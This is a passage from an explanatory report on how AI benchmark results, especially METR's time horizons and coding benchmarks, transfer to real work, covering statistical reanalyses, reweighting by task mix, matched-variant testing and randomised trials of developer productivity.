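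The comparison covers less than two and a half years, because earlier models failed all of these longer tasks. It also measures progress in percentage points, which don't correspond to a fixed number of doublings of the time horizon. On the illustrative curve, a 40-point rise corresponds to 3.7 doublings if it starts at 10% and 3.0 if it starts at 40%. The finding of similar rates is therefore approximate. It also doesn't cover tasks as messy as writing a research paper, because METR had no such tasks.

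### Whose time does a horizon measure?

METR's contractors were skilled professionals but had no previous experience with the projects. To see how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues used five issues that METR's staff had to resolve in one of its own code repositories. On the four issues with times for both groups, the regular maintainers took 5 to 20 minutes, while outside contractors took 69 to 113 minutes, or 5 to 18 times as long. One of the contractors' solutions still needed changes before METR could use it.

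The models' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. One task, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted it about 30 times in total and never fully succeeded. Those failures would be surprising for a five-minute task, but less so for one that took a contractor 93 minutes, well beyond the time horizons of all three models.

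A time horizon therefore compares an agent with a capable outsider. Suppose a software firm uses an agent with a horizon of 60 minutes. By METR's ratios, a task that this agent completes half the time would take one of the firm's own maintainers 3 to 12 minutes. Someone also has to check the agent's work, which took METR's maintainers an average of 3.5 minutes per attempt, so the firm might save very little time. If the firm would otherwise have hired a contractor, 60 minutes is the right comparison.

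Four tasks from one repository are too few to establish a general ratio, but a similar difference probably exists in other jobs. A human resources employee who handled the company's last merger would know where to find the old service records, while an outsider would have to search for them.

### The dispute over METR's graph

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's headline result should have been performance on the messier half of its tasks, since METR considers those closer to real work. No model succeeded on more than 30% of that half. Witkin is right that the published horizons overstate how well models would do at work. But the messier tasks also tend to be longer, so the 30% figure reflects both length and messiness.

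Witkin also criticises METR's figures for how long humans take to complete the tasks. METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly from people recruited through its staff's professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, although it also offered bonuses for speed. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, participants spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

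Defenders of the graph reply that such errors would affect all horizons equally and leave the growth rate unchanged. Witkin answers that the errors may be uneven, because people with the right expertise might do the long tasks much faster but could hardly do the shortest ones any faster. In that case, true growth would be slower than METR reports.

The rise from 2 seconds to 110 minutes is 11.7 doublings. If experts would do the longer tasks five times faster but the shortest ones no faster, 9.4 doublings remain, and the doubling time increases from 207 days to about 258. If they would do the longer tasks 18 times faster, it increases to about 320 days. Growth over the whole period would still be rapid. An error that differs between short and long tasks could distort the growth rate much more over a shorter period, such as the one from GPT-4o to o3, which covers only 3.6 doublings.

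METR's own data give some reason to expect the opposite error. Kwa and colleagues computed horizons on SWE-bench Verified, where programmers had estimated how long each repair would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. Contractors took about eight times the estimate on four of the easiest repairs, but about as long as estimated on two repairs in the one-to-four-hour group. If experience mainly speeds up short tasks, horizons would grow faster when measured in an experienced engineer's time than in a contractor's.

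| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.2 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |

Horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. However, six repairs are very few, and the programmers may have underestimated how long the easy ones take. The two doubling times also show that the measured rate of progress can vary by a factor of two between sets of software tasks.

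*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later reanalysis, supports METR on the long-term trend. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts, which METR had left out, raised them by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not test from the data whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. That is the kind of uneven error that worries Witkin, and it could change the doubling time.

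Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's paper, acknowledged in January 2026 that METR's tasks are better defined than much real work and require less background knowledge. He also acknowledged that horizons differ between fields. Horizons in mathematics are similar to those on METR's tasks, but those for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. He added that an employer can't safely delegate every task shorter than an agent's horizon, because some work requires success rates of 98% or more.

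Kwa still defends the long-run trend, because the tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000 and errors in the human completion times are small by comparison. He also passes on a colleague's warning that the human times for most of the longer tasks are estimated rather than measured, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

### Can developers train on tidy tasks?

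Kwa raises another problem, which better human timings would not solve. Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at tasks and makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Developers use it extensively on the kinds of tasks that a program can grade, so Kwa thinks it is hard to build an automatically graded benchmark that doesn't overestimate performance in real work. This training would also be a reason for performance to improve faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones.

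METR found that AI performance improved at similar rates on the messy and tidy halves of its tasks. This doesn't rule out slower progress on work that a program can't grade, because a program scored the tasks in both halves and developers could have trained on similar ones. A better test would compare progress on work that a program can grade with progress on work that it can't.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some indirect evidence about the rate of progress. It found acceleration on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check answers. It found none on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark whose format recent training has not focused on. But it had only about a year of earlier data for that benchmark, so it could have missed a change.

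METR has since added tasks that depend more on judgement. It also needed longer tasks, because the original ones were becoming too easy. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks that determined the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

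METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold when they doubled every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* had already reported this faster pace from an earlier update.

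Models did less well on the tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can't easily train models on such work, because no program can quickly check whether an evaluation will be useful to researchers.

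These results fit Kwa's argument, but they show only that performance is lower on such tasks. To find out whether it is also improving more slowly, METR would need to compare older and newer models on the same tasks. A count of useful evaluations is also a poor measure of progress, because it stays at zero until a model produces one, even if the failed attempts are getting better.

### Is every doubling the same size?

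METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, two statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. The simpler of their two versions is

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where P is the probability of success, α is the model's ability, β is the same for all models, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine its shape.

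They found that f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on new tasks better than METR's approach did, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

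The reanalysis of METR's data is consistent with exponential growth. The models' abilities, rescaled but not converted into minutes, matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit). METR's graph is therefore a good record of ability on its tasks, even where the conversion into human time is inaccurate. But the relation between time and difficulty may change for tasks longer than the roughly 30 hours the data cover, which makes the newest horizons harder to interpret. The reanalysis also assumes that METR's tasks represent real work, so it cannot show whether growth is equally fast under messier conditions.

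In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection to measuring rates of progress. Even when a benchmark ranks models correctly, a small step in score may correspond to a large step in real ability, or the reverse. Time horizons partly address this by using human time, a unit that has meaning outside the benchmark. But the flat region shows that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in ability.

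### Level, ranking and trend

The evidence is strongest for an effect on the level of scores. Restoring a missing condition lowered scores in most of the matched experiments, and in METR's different set of tasks, higher messiness ratings also went with lower scores. The effect varies widely in size and has exceptions, such as o1's better results with meaningless file names.

The evidence on rankings is mixed. The six models in the table above are in almost the same order on both sets of tasks, and the only two that swap places are nearly tied on SWE-bench Verified. The order of the three agents in WorkWorlds didn't change when they had to find the files themselves. But GPT-5 fell from second place to joint last among five models when maintainers judged its code. Large differences between models usually persist, but small ones are unreliable even without a change in conditions. Kwa sees little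 point in asking whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

Whether the missing conditions alter the rate of progress depends on the kind of work. Rapid progress on software tasks that a program can grade is well established, but the exact doubling time is uncertain. The only evidence on whether AI improves as fast on messier tasks of this kind is one comparison by METR, which ends in May 2025. There is little evidence either way for work that requires human judgement. Maintainers' acceptance of AI-written code seemed to rise more slowly than test scores, but the difference could be due to chance.

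Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reports that the horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph predicted. But four months is a short period, and those extrapolations rely on an index of other benchmark scores. It is therefore plausible that AI is improving more slowly at messy work, but nobody has measured this well yet.

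## How can one estimate how a score will transfer to deployment?

To estimate how well its model will do in deployment, a company has to find out which conditions missing from the benchmark occur in its own work, how often each occurs, and how well the model does under each. It can't subtract a standard figure from the benchmark score, because these conditions affect scores by very different amounts.

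### From a score to a claim

Educational testing has a method for deciding what a score supports. The measurement theorists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a test, so the same test can support one conclusion and not another. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the method in four steps. The researcher states the conclusion precisely, lists the conditions under which it follows from the score, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

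In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to AI. They first ask whether a claim is about something directly observable (a criterion) or an abstract ability (a construct). Suppose a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that it can also answer textbook questions on linear algebra is about a criterion, and anyone with the textbook can check it. The claim that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert is about a construct and needs far more evidence, including an account of what mathematical reasoning is.

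Messick considered every kind of validity part of construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues disagree, because a test can be a useful predictor even if nobody agrees which ability it measures. Their view suits the company, which doesn't need to know whether the model "understands" human resources. It could claim that payroll will be able to use at least 70% of the model's dates without changing them.

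Kane divides the path from a score to a decision into four inferences. The table applies them to this claim.

| Inference | What has to be true | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Payroll could use a date that matches the key | Payroll staff review a sample of matching answers |
| Generalisation | The model would do as well on more items of the same kind | A large set of independent items that the model has not trained on |
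| Extrapolation | The model would do as well on office cases | Results on real cases |
| Decision | That success rate is good enough to use the model | The cost of errors and checking, and the staff's own error rate |

Evidence for one of Kane's four inferences does little to support the others. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used the four inferences to check a price index for AI services. The index adjusts prices for the ability of the models on sale, which Zhu estimated from benchmark scores. Ten of the benchmarks link older models to newer ones. Zhu could test nine of these, and six behaved differently for models from different years, possibly because some models had trained on the questions.

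Leaving out the six hardly changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998). But under two of the three statistical methods Zhu tried, it roughly halved the index's estimate of how much of the price fall came from better models. The distances between models had changed, so checking only the ranking would not have revealed the problem.

### When the mix of tasks differs

Extrapolation can fail simply because the office has a different mix of tasks from the benchmark. Let s(x) be the model's success rate under condition x, q(x) the share of benchmark tasks with that condition, and p(x) its share of the real work. Then

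benchmark score = Σ q(x) s(x)

deployment success rate = Σ p(x) s(x)

where Σ means the sum over all conditions. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of static tasks and 60% of tasks that change while it works. If 95% of the benchmark tasks are static, its score is

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.885

If half of the real tasks change, its success rate in deployment is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75

The model is equally good in both settings, and the difference comes entirely from the mix of conditions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) recommends this kind of reweighting and suggests using usage logs to estimate each condition's share of deployment. An organisation can also give more weight to conditions in which errors do more harm, but the result is then no longer a success rate.

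If the benchmark contains no changing tasks, its results are not enough to calculate the deployment rate. When half the deployment tasks change, the rate could be anywhere from 0.45, if the model fails every changing task, to 0.95, if it completes them all. The table shows how this range varies with the share of changing tasks.

| Share of changing tasks in the job | Success rate if the model completes 60% of them | Possible range if nobody has tested them |
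|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.885 | 0.855 to 0.905 |
| 25% | 0.825 | 0.675 to 0.925 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.95 |

The width of the range equals the share of work that nobody has tested, so a benchmark can leave out a rare condition with little harm to the estimate. Further assumptions narrow the range. For example, if changes never make a task easier, the upper limit in the last row falls from 0.95 to 0.9.

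Whether the range matters depends on the decision. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) calls a benchmark complete for a decision if every system with the same benchmark results calls for the same action. If the company requires a 70% success rate, a score of 0.9 on static tasks is enough when 5% of the work changes, since the worst case is 85.5%, but not when half the work changes. The paper also illustrates the danger of trusting a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. In a controlled test, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so in 94.98% of cases for the property that the benchmark measured, but in only 10.07% for a deployment property that it didn't measure.

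The mix can also determine which model is better. Suppose a second model succeeds on 85% of static tasks and 75% of changing ones. It scores lower than the first model on the benchmark, 0.845 to 0.885, but higher in a job where half the tasks change, 0.80 to 0.75. The two are equal when a quarter of the tasks change. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026), which compares methods of finding the skill an agent needs, reports that changing the weights of two types of query changed which method led, even though every method's answers stayed the same.

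Many benchmarks give each subject equal weight, whatever its share of real use. Gans compares this to measuring a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but people crossing the bridge spend 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span beneath them is 6.8 metres. If a model is weak in the areas that take up most of the work, an equally weighted score will overstate how well it does in real use. In Gans's basic model, the average error users experience is twice what such a benchmark would suggest. The factor of two follows from assumptions about how knowledge is spread, so it isn't an estimate for any real system.

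### What reweighting assumes

Reweighting works only if the benchmark contains every condition that occurs in the job, a requirement that statisticians call overlap. For example, if a model had no colleagues in the test, reweighting cannot show how it would ask colleagues for help. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) reweights benchmark tasks to test whether a comparison between agents still holds, and warns that the method does not cover absent tasks or arbitrary deployment traffic.

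A few examples of a condition are enough for overlap but too few for a precise estimate. A benchmark of 400 tasks with the 95/5 mix has only 20 changing tasks. The overall score has a margin of error of about 3 points, but reweighting it for the 50/50 job makes half the estimate depend on those 20 tasks. This increases the margin to about 11 points, so the deployment rate could be from 64% to 86%.

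The success rates also have to be the same on the job as in the test. They may differ because companies often deploy models with different settings, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the harness and how much computation the model may use. A provider may also update the model after the test.

Even with the same model and settings, a success rate can differ between the benchmark and deployment if a condition is defined too broadly. For example, early and late amendments to the merger agreement both count as changes, but late ones leave more work to repair. If the benchmark contains mostly early amendments and the office sees mostly late ones, the 60% success rate will be too high for the office. An evaluator can split the condition into early and late changes, but will then have fewer examples of each.

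The deployment shares can be wrong too. Gans points out that people who learn where a model fails stop giving it those tasks. A company that estimated the shares from these users' logs would underestimate how many difficult tasks the model would face if it had to handle all the work. Avoiding those tasks can also hide progress, because nobody discovers that a newer model can do them.

### Matched variants

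An evaluator can estimate how a condition changes the success rate by testing each task with and without that condition. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this for four features of an agent's working environment. It has 36 families of invented office tasks that use accounting, email, file and calendar records. In one family, the agent has to decide whether to escalate an overdue case.

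The request, facts and correct answer stay fixed within a family. A program then changes one of four things: the number of tools registered in the system, the number the model can see, the number of steps the work requires, or the format of the records the system returns. The team tested 21 configurations, each a model with its settings.

The number of visible tools had the largest effect of the three features that act directly on the model. The comparison between 8 and 128 tools had 3,024 matched pairs. In 472 of them, the agent succeeded with 8 tools and failed with 128, and in 101 the reverse happened. The effect is therefore

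(101 − 472) / 3,024 = −0.123

or a loss of 12.3 percentage points. Pairing compares each task with itself, so an unlucky selection of hard tasks in one condition cannot create the difference. The evaluator has to count gains as well as losses, because some results change by chance. When Xu and colleagues repeated some of their runs under identical conditions, about 12% of the results disagreed.

The 3,024 pairs are not independent, since they come from the same 36 families and 21 configurations. To estimate the uncertainty, the team repeatedly resampled whole families and recalculated the effect, which gave an interval from −14.6 to −9.9 points. Resampling configurations instead gave a wider interval, from −19.8 to −5.7. The first interval is relevant to someone who wants to know how these configurations would do on similar tasks, and the second to someone who plans to use another model.

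An average can also hide large differences between models. Requiring more steps changed the average success rate by only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance, but it lowered Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate by 30.6 points and raised HY4 Preview's by 34.7. A company planning to use Gemini 3.6 Flash therefore could not rely on the average.

### Why conditions can't always be added up

The effect of more visible tools depended strongly on how much text a model could generate in one response. The standard limit was 1,024 tokens, and reaching it ended the attempt. With 128 visible tools, 411 attempts ended this way, 391 of them before the agent had used any tool. Some models had apparently used all 1,024 tokens on reasoning.

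Xu and colleagues then raised the limit to 16,384 tokens for the six configurations that reached it most often. For these configurations, the loss from seeing more tools shrank from 43.7 points to 2.7. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of adding tools depends on the token limit. A developer who had tested only the lower limit might have concluded that these models were bad at choosing between tools, even though raising the limit removed most of the loss.

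Similar interactions could occur in the merger job. Suppose searching for the files lowers success from 90% to 80% when the agent has all day, and a two-hour deadline lowers it from 90% to 85% when the agent already has the files. Adding the two losses predicts 75% for an agent that has to search under the deadline. But if searching takes most of the two hours, the real rate might be 50%.

To find out whether two conditions interact, an evaluator needs four versions of each task: with neither condition, with each one alone, and with both. Six conditions that are each present or absent have 64 combinations, but an evaluator can reduce the number of versions by testing only the combinations that are common in the job. Not every pair will interact. Xu and colleagues, for example, found no reliable interaction between the number of visible tools and the number of steps.

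Matched variants measure roughly how much a condition affects performance on the tasks tested, but not how often the condition occurs at work. The variants can also differ in more ways than the evaluator intended. In ToolBottleneckBench, tasks with more steps also have longer chains of dependent information and produce more text for the model to read, so the results do not show which of these matters.

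### Comparing scores with outcomes across models

A researcher who has deployment results for many models can test a benchmark's predictive validity directly, without checking the individual conditions, by seeing whether models with higher scores perform better in deployment. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should rank agents by predictive validity instead of average scores, because users care whether the ranking holds on other tasks.

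Their main evidence comes from a competition for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. The organisers compared teams' rankings on a public leaderboard with their rankings on a hidden test. The correlation was 0.69 for the 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 for the 13 in the execution track. But 13 teams are too few to establish the relation in the execution track, where the interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45 and the true relation could be anything from a strong reversal to moderate agreement. The hidden test also did not measure performance in deployment. Even in the planning track, where the rankings agreed fairly well, hidden scores were 11.3 points lower on average, so the public scores overstated how well teams would do on the hidden test.

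A real relation between benchmark scores and success at work can be hard to see among models with similar scores. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 across all models, but a buyer is choosing from a shortlist whose scores vary only a quarter as much. If the scatter around the trend is the same, the correlation within the shortlist is only about 0.46. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions error-prone models that had similar benchmark scores to more reliable ones, and a buyer choosing between those would have learned little from the scores.

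A wide range can cause the opposite mistake. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so any two measures of ability will correlate if the sample covers several years. Nearly any test will rank a model from 2025 above GPT-2, for example. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and warned that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension of general capability dominates the scores.

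Zhu's measure of ability correlated with release date at 0.88, and Zhu says almost any competent measure would pass such a check. If a benchmark and success at work each correlated with release date at 0.88 and had nothing else in common, they would still correlate with each other at about 0.77 (0.88 × 0.88). A researcher can reduce this problem by comparing models released within a few months of each other, or by testing whether the benchmark improves on a prediction from release date alone.

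Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, made a stricter check of this kind. They tested 23 models from six families on four benchmarks of common sense, revised versions of those four, and eight other tests that should require common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what someone falsely believes. Some simple correlations were high, such as 0.883 between WinoGrande and the test of false beliefs. But none remained statistically significant after they accounted for model size, model family, performance on unrelated benchmarks and the number of comparisons.

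With only 23 models, that analysis could easily have missed a real relation, so Gevers and Daelemans also tried to predict the results of each family from the other five. For false beliefs, model size and the unrelated benchmarks predicted worse than guessing the average. Adding the common-sense scores explained about 48% of the variation in accuracy. For sarcasm, no version of the prediction beat guessing the average. A common-sense score can therefore help predict performance on one task but not on another that seems to need the same ability.

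Overall, the benchmarks revised to fix faults did not predict the other tests better than the originals did. Removing faulty items may still be worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee better prediction.

All eight outcomes in this study were themselves tests. This weakness is common. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* points out that researchers can often check a new benchmark only against an older one that may itself be invalid. Few companies will try 20 models on the same real work, so correlation across models is more practical for benchmark developers and large platforms than for a single buyer, who usually has to study one or two systems closely.

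### Four ways to study real work

An organisation can study a system on its own work in several ways.

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past work | How the agent does on a fair sample of earlier cases | How people would have responded to the agent | Restoring old files and grading the results |
| Silent running beside staff | How the agent does on current cases | Work that requires it to contact people or change records | Staff time to compare two answers to each case |
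| Randomised trial | How using the agent affects time, errors and acceptance | Other teams, and effects that take longer to appear | Many cases, some with errors that reach people |
| Usage records | What happens when people use the agent as they choose | The cause of any difference, unless access changed for an outside reason | Little to collect, but a lot to interpret |

In a replay, the company gives the agent cases that its staff have already finished. *K-Bench* uses real requests from scientists in a similar way and compares models on the same request. If the company draws the cases at random from everything that came in, the sample will have the right mix of tasks. The company has to restore the files as they were on the day each case came in, because a later email might contain the answer. Using recent cases reduces the risk that the model has seen them in training.

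A replay becomes unreliable when the agent does something the staff did not. If it asks the benefits administrator a question nobody asked at the time, the records contain no reply. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) states the equivalent requirement for judging a new system by an older system's saved outputs. The older system must have had some chance of producing every output the new one might produce. For this reason, Xu and colleagues reran every version instead of replaying saved records when they compared ways of repairing an agent's failures.

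In silent running, the agent works on live cases while staff do the same work as usual, and nobody acts on the agent's answers. The answers to these cases don't exist yet, so they can't be in the files or the training data. Silent running also shows whether the agent can handle the company's current systems. But the agent can't email a former employee or enter a date in the payroll system. Reviewers should judge the agent's answers before they see the staff's, or they may treat every difference as the agent's mistake.

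A randomised trial assigns cases or employees at random to a group with the agent or a group without it. Random assignment makes the groups similar, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce is an effect of the agent. That difference also includes effects that the other designs miss, such as the time staff spend checking the work. But the sample has to be large. To detect a fall in payroll's acceptance rate from 90% to 85% by the usual statistical standards, the company would need about 700 cases in each group.

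*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) lists other weaknesses of such trials. Developers may work differently when they know researchers are studying them, and they often don't use the tool they are assigned. Many trials also give them tasks made for the study instead of their own. A company that randomises its ordinary cases avoids the last problem but not the first two.

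Usage records avoid these problems because they come from people's normal work, but people choose which model to use for each task. In Hua's data from seven days in July and August 2026, developers merged code changes made with Claude Opus 4.8 more often than those made with Fable 5, by 2.6 percentage points, although Fable 5 had the higher benchmark score. When Hua compared changes by the same developer in the same project, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and could have been due to chance. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from which developers used each model and on which projects.

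An event outside the users' control can make usage records more informative. In June 2026, a US export control directive removed access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua compared the change in results over those days for people who lost the model with the change for people who had never used it. For example, if acceptance fell by 4 points in the first group and 3 in the second, the estimated effect of losing the model would be a 1-point drop. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the directive. Companies can set up a similar comparison by giving a new model to some teams a few weeks before others, in random order.

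### A procedure for an organisation

The company in the merger example could combine these methods and start with the cheapest.

1. **Write down the claim and the decision.** The company states what counts as success, who judges it and what rate it requires. Here, payroll must be able to use at least 70% of the dates without changes.

2. **Describe the work.** Staff take a random sample of perhaps 200 recent cases and record which conditions each involved, such as missing files, conflicting records or a change partway through. They include cases that nobody would currently give to an agent.

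3. **Compare the work with the benchmark.** The company reweights the published results if the benchmark reports them by condition, and calculates a range if it lacks some conditions. If the whole range is above or below 70%, and the scoring and settings match the company's own, more testing is unlikely to change the decision.

4. **Test the condition that contributes most to the uncertainty.** If half the cases change partway through and the benchmark has none, the range is 45% to 95%. Suppose the company then tries the agent on 100 changing cases and it succeeds on 60. The margin of error for those cases is about 10 points, which narrows the range for the whole job to roughly 70% to 80%, if the 90% for static cases is accurate. Replayed cases will do if the agent doesn't need replies from anyone. Matched variants are worth the extra work if the company wants to know why the agent fails,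 for example to decide whether a longer response limit would help.

5. **Run the agent silently with its final settings.** It should have the same model, harness, limits and file access that it will have in use. Payroll judges the dates, and the company records how long each one takes to check and correct.

6. **Introduce it for a random share of cases.** Staff check every date before it reaches an employee, at least at first. The company compares errors, delays and total staff time with those for the remaining cases, and counts the cases that staff took back from the agent as failures.

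7. **Repeat the relevant steps after a change.** A new model or harness can alter the success rates, so the company should rerun a fixed set of cases. A new kind of work alters the shares instead. If the company's next merger is with a firm that keeps its records on paper, the old estimate may be wrong even though the agent is the same.

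## What happened when benchmark results were compared with actual use?

Suppose the company in the merger example buys an agent with a high benchmark score, but six months later payroll still doesn't get service dates any faster. The test may have been too easy, for example because it supplied the right files. The staff may be using the agent badly, by pasting in only half of the merger agreement or overlooking correct answers. Or the agent may work, but the company is adopting it slowly. Hardly anyone uses it because the legal department hasn't approved it for confidential records.

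An agent can do worse in actual use than on a benchmark because the test was too easy, because people use the agent poorly, or because adoption is slow. Only the first is a fault of the benchmark, since the other two can hold back results even when the score accurately measures what the agent can do.

### Experienced developers with early-2025 tools

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of about five years. The developers listed 246 tasks that the projects needed, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most of them used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

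Judging by benchmarks, AI should have helped software developers a lot. In August 2025, METR put the leading models' success rate on SWE-bench Verified at 70–75%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about half of METR's own test tasks that take a person an hour. The developers in METR's trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and the economists and machine-learning researchers METR asked expected even larger savings. Instead, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). After the trial, the developers still estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

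METR's small pilot, in which staff reviewed an agent's patches, used tasks from this trial, and the results suggest how developers using AI may have lost time. The 15 patches needed an estimated 42 minutes of repair on average, while the original developers had taken an average of 78 minutes to do the tasks themselves. A developer would therefore be faster without AI if writing a prompt, waiting for the agent and reading its code took more than the remaining 36 minutes. METR suspects that AI looked so much better on benchmarks than in the trial partly because automatic scoring doesn't count most of these repairs.

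An easy test is probably only part of the explanation. The developers knew their code very well and could often do the work quickly without AI. They also made the understandable mistake of continuing to use AI on tasks where it slowed them down, because they thought it was helping.

METR (2025) describes the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. The projects were large and mature, with strict rules on tests and documentation, so the same tools might have saved time on a new project with looser standards. The tools are also nearly two years old now.

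### Why the follow-up was hard to read

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The table shows its raw results beside those of the first trial.

| Group | Time taken with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
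| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero effect. METR also thinks the trial missed much of the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer told METR that he avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours.

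Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on six of them and by 80% on the other four, reducing the total from 100 hours to 65. If the developer submits only the first six tasks, the trial measures a saving of 5% instead of 35%. METR believes that only a minority of tasks and developers were missing, so the real error may be smaller.

Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long the original task had taken. The quality of the finished work also sometimes differed between tasks done with AI and those done without it. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people too. METR concludes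 that AI was probably saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much.

AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) distinguishes the speed-up on the tasks people did before they had AI, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. It expects the first to be the smallest and the second to be the largest.

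Suppose an analyst used to spend seven hours a day on reports and one hour on charts, and AI makes charts ten times faster but does nothing for reports. The old workday would now take 7.1 hours, a speed-up of about 1.1. But if the analyst now spends four hours on each, the same work would have taken 44 hours without AI (4 for reports and 40 for charts), a speed-up of 5.5. The value of the work has grown by less than 5.5 times, since most of those charts weren't worth making when each one took an hour. An analyst who reports being five times faster and an evaluator who measures a 10% gain on last year's tasks could both be right.

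### One fixed task, two models

One remedy METR considered was to give everyone the same task, which it tried in a pilot published on 30 November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

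This design prevents participants from holding back tasks, and nobody has to work without AI. It also includes a person who directs and corrects the model, which most benchmarks leave out. But METR again fixed the task by choosing the problem and the measure of success, and participants didn't have to decide whether a faster script was worth a day's work. A script's runtime is also easy to measure automatically, so this is the kind of work on which benchmark scores are most likely to carry over to actual use.

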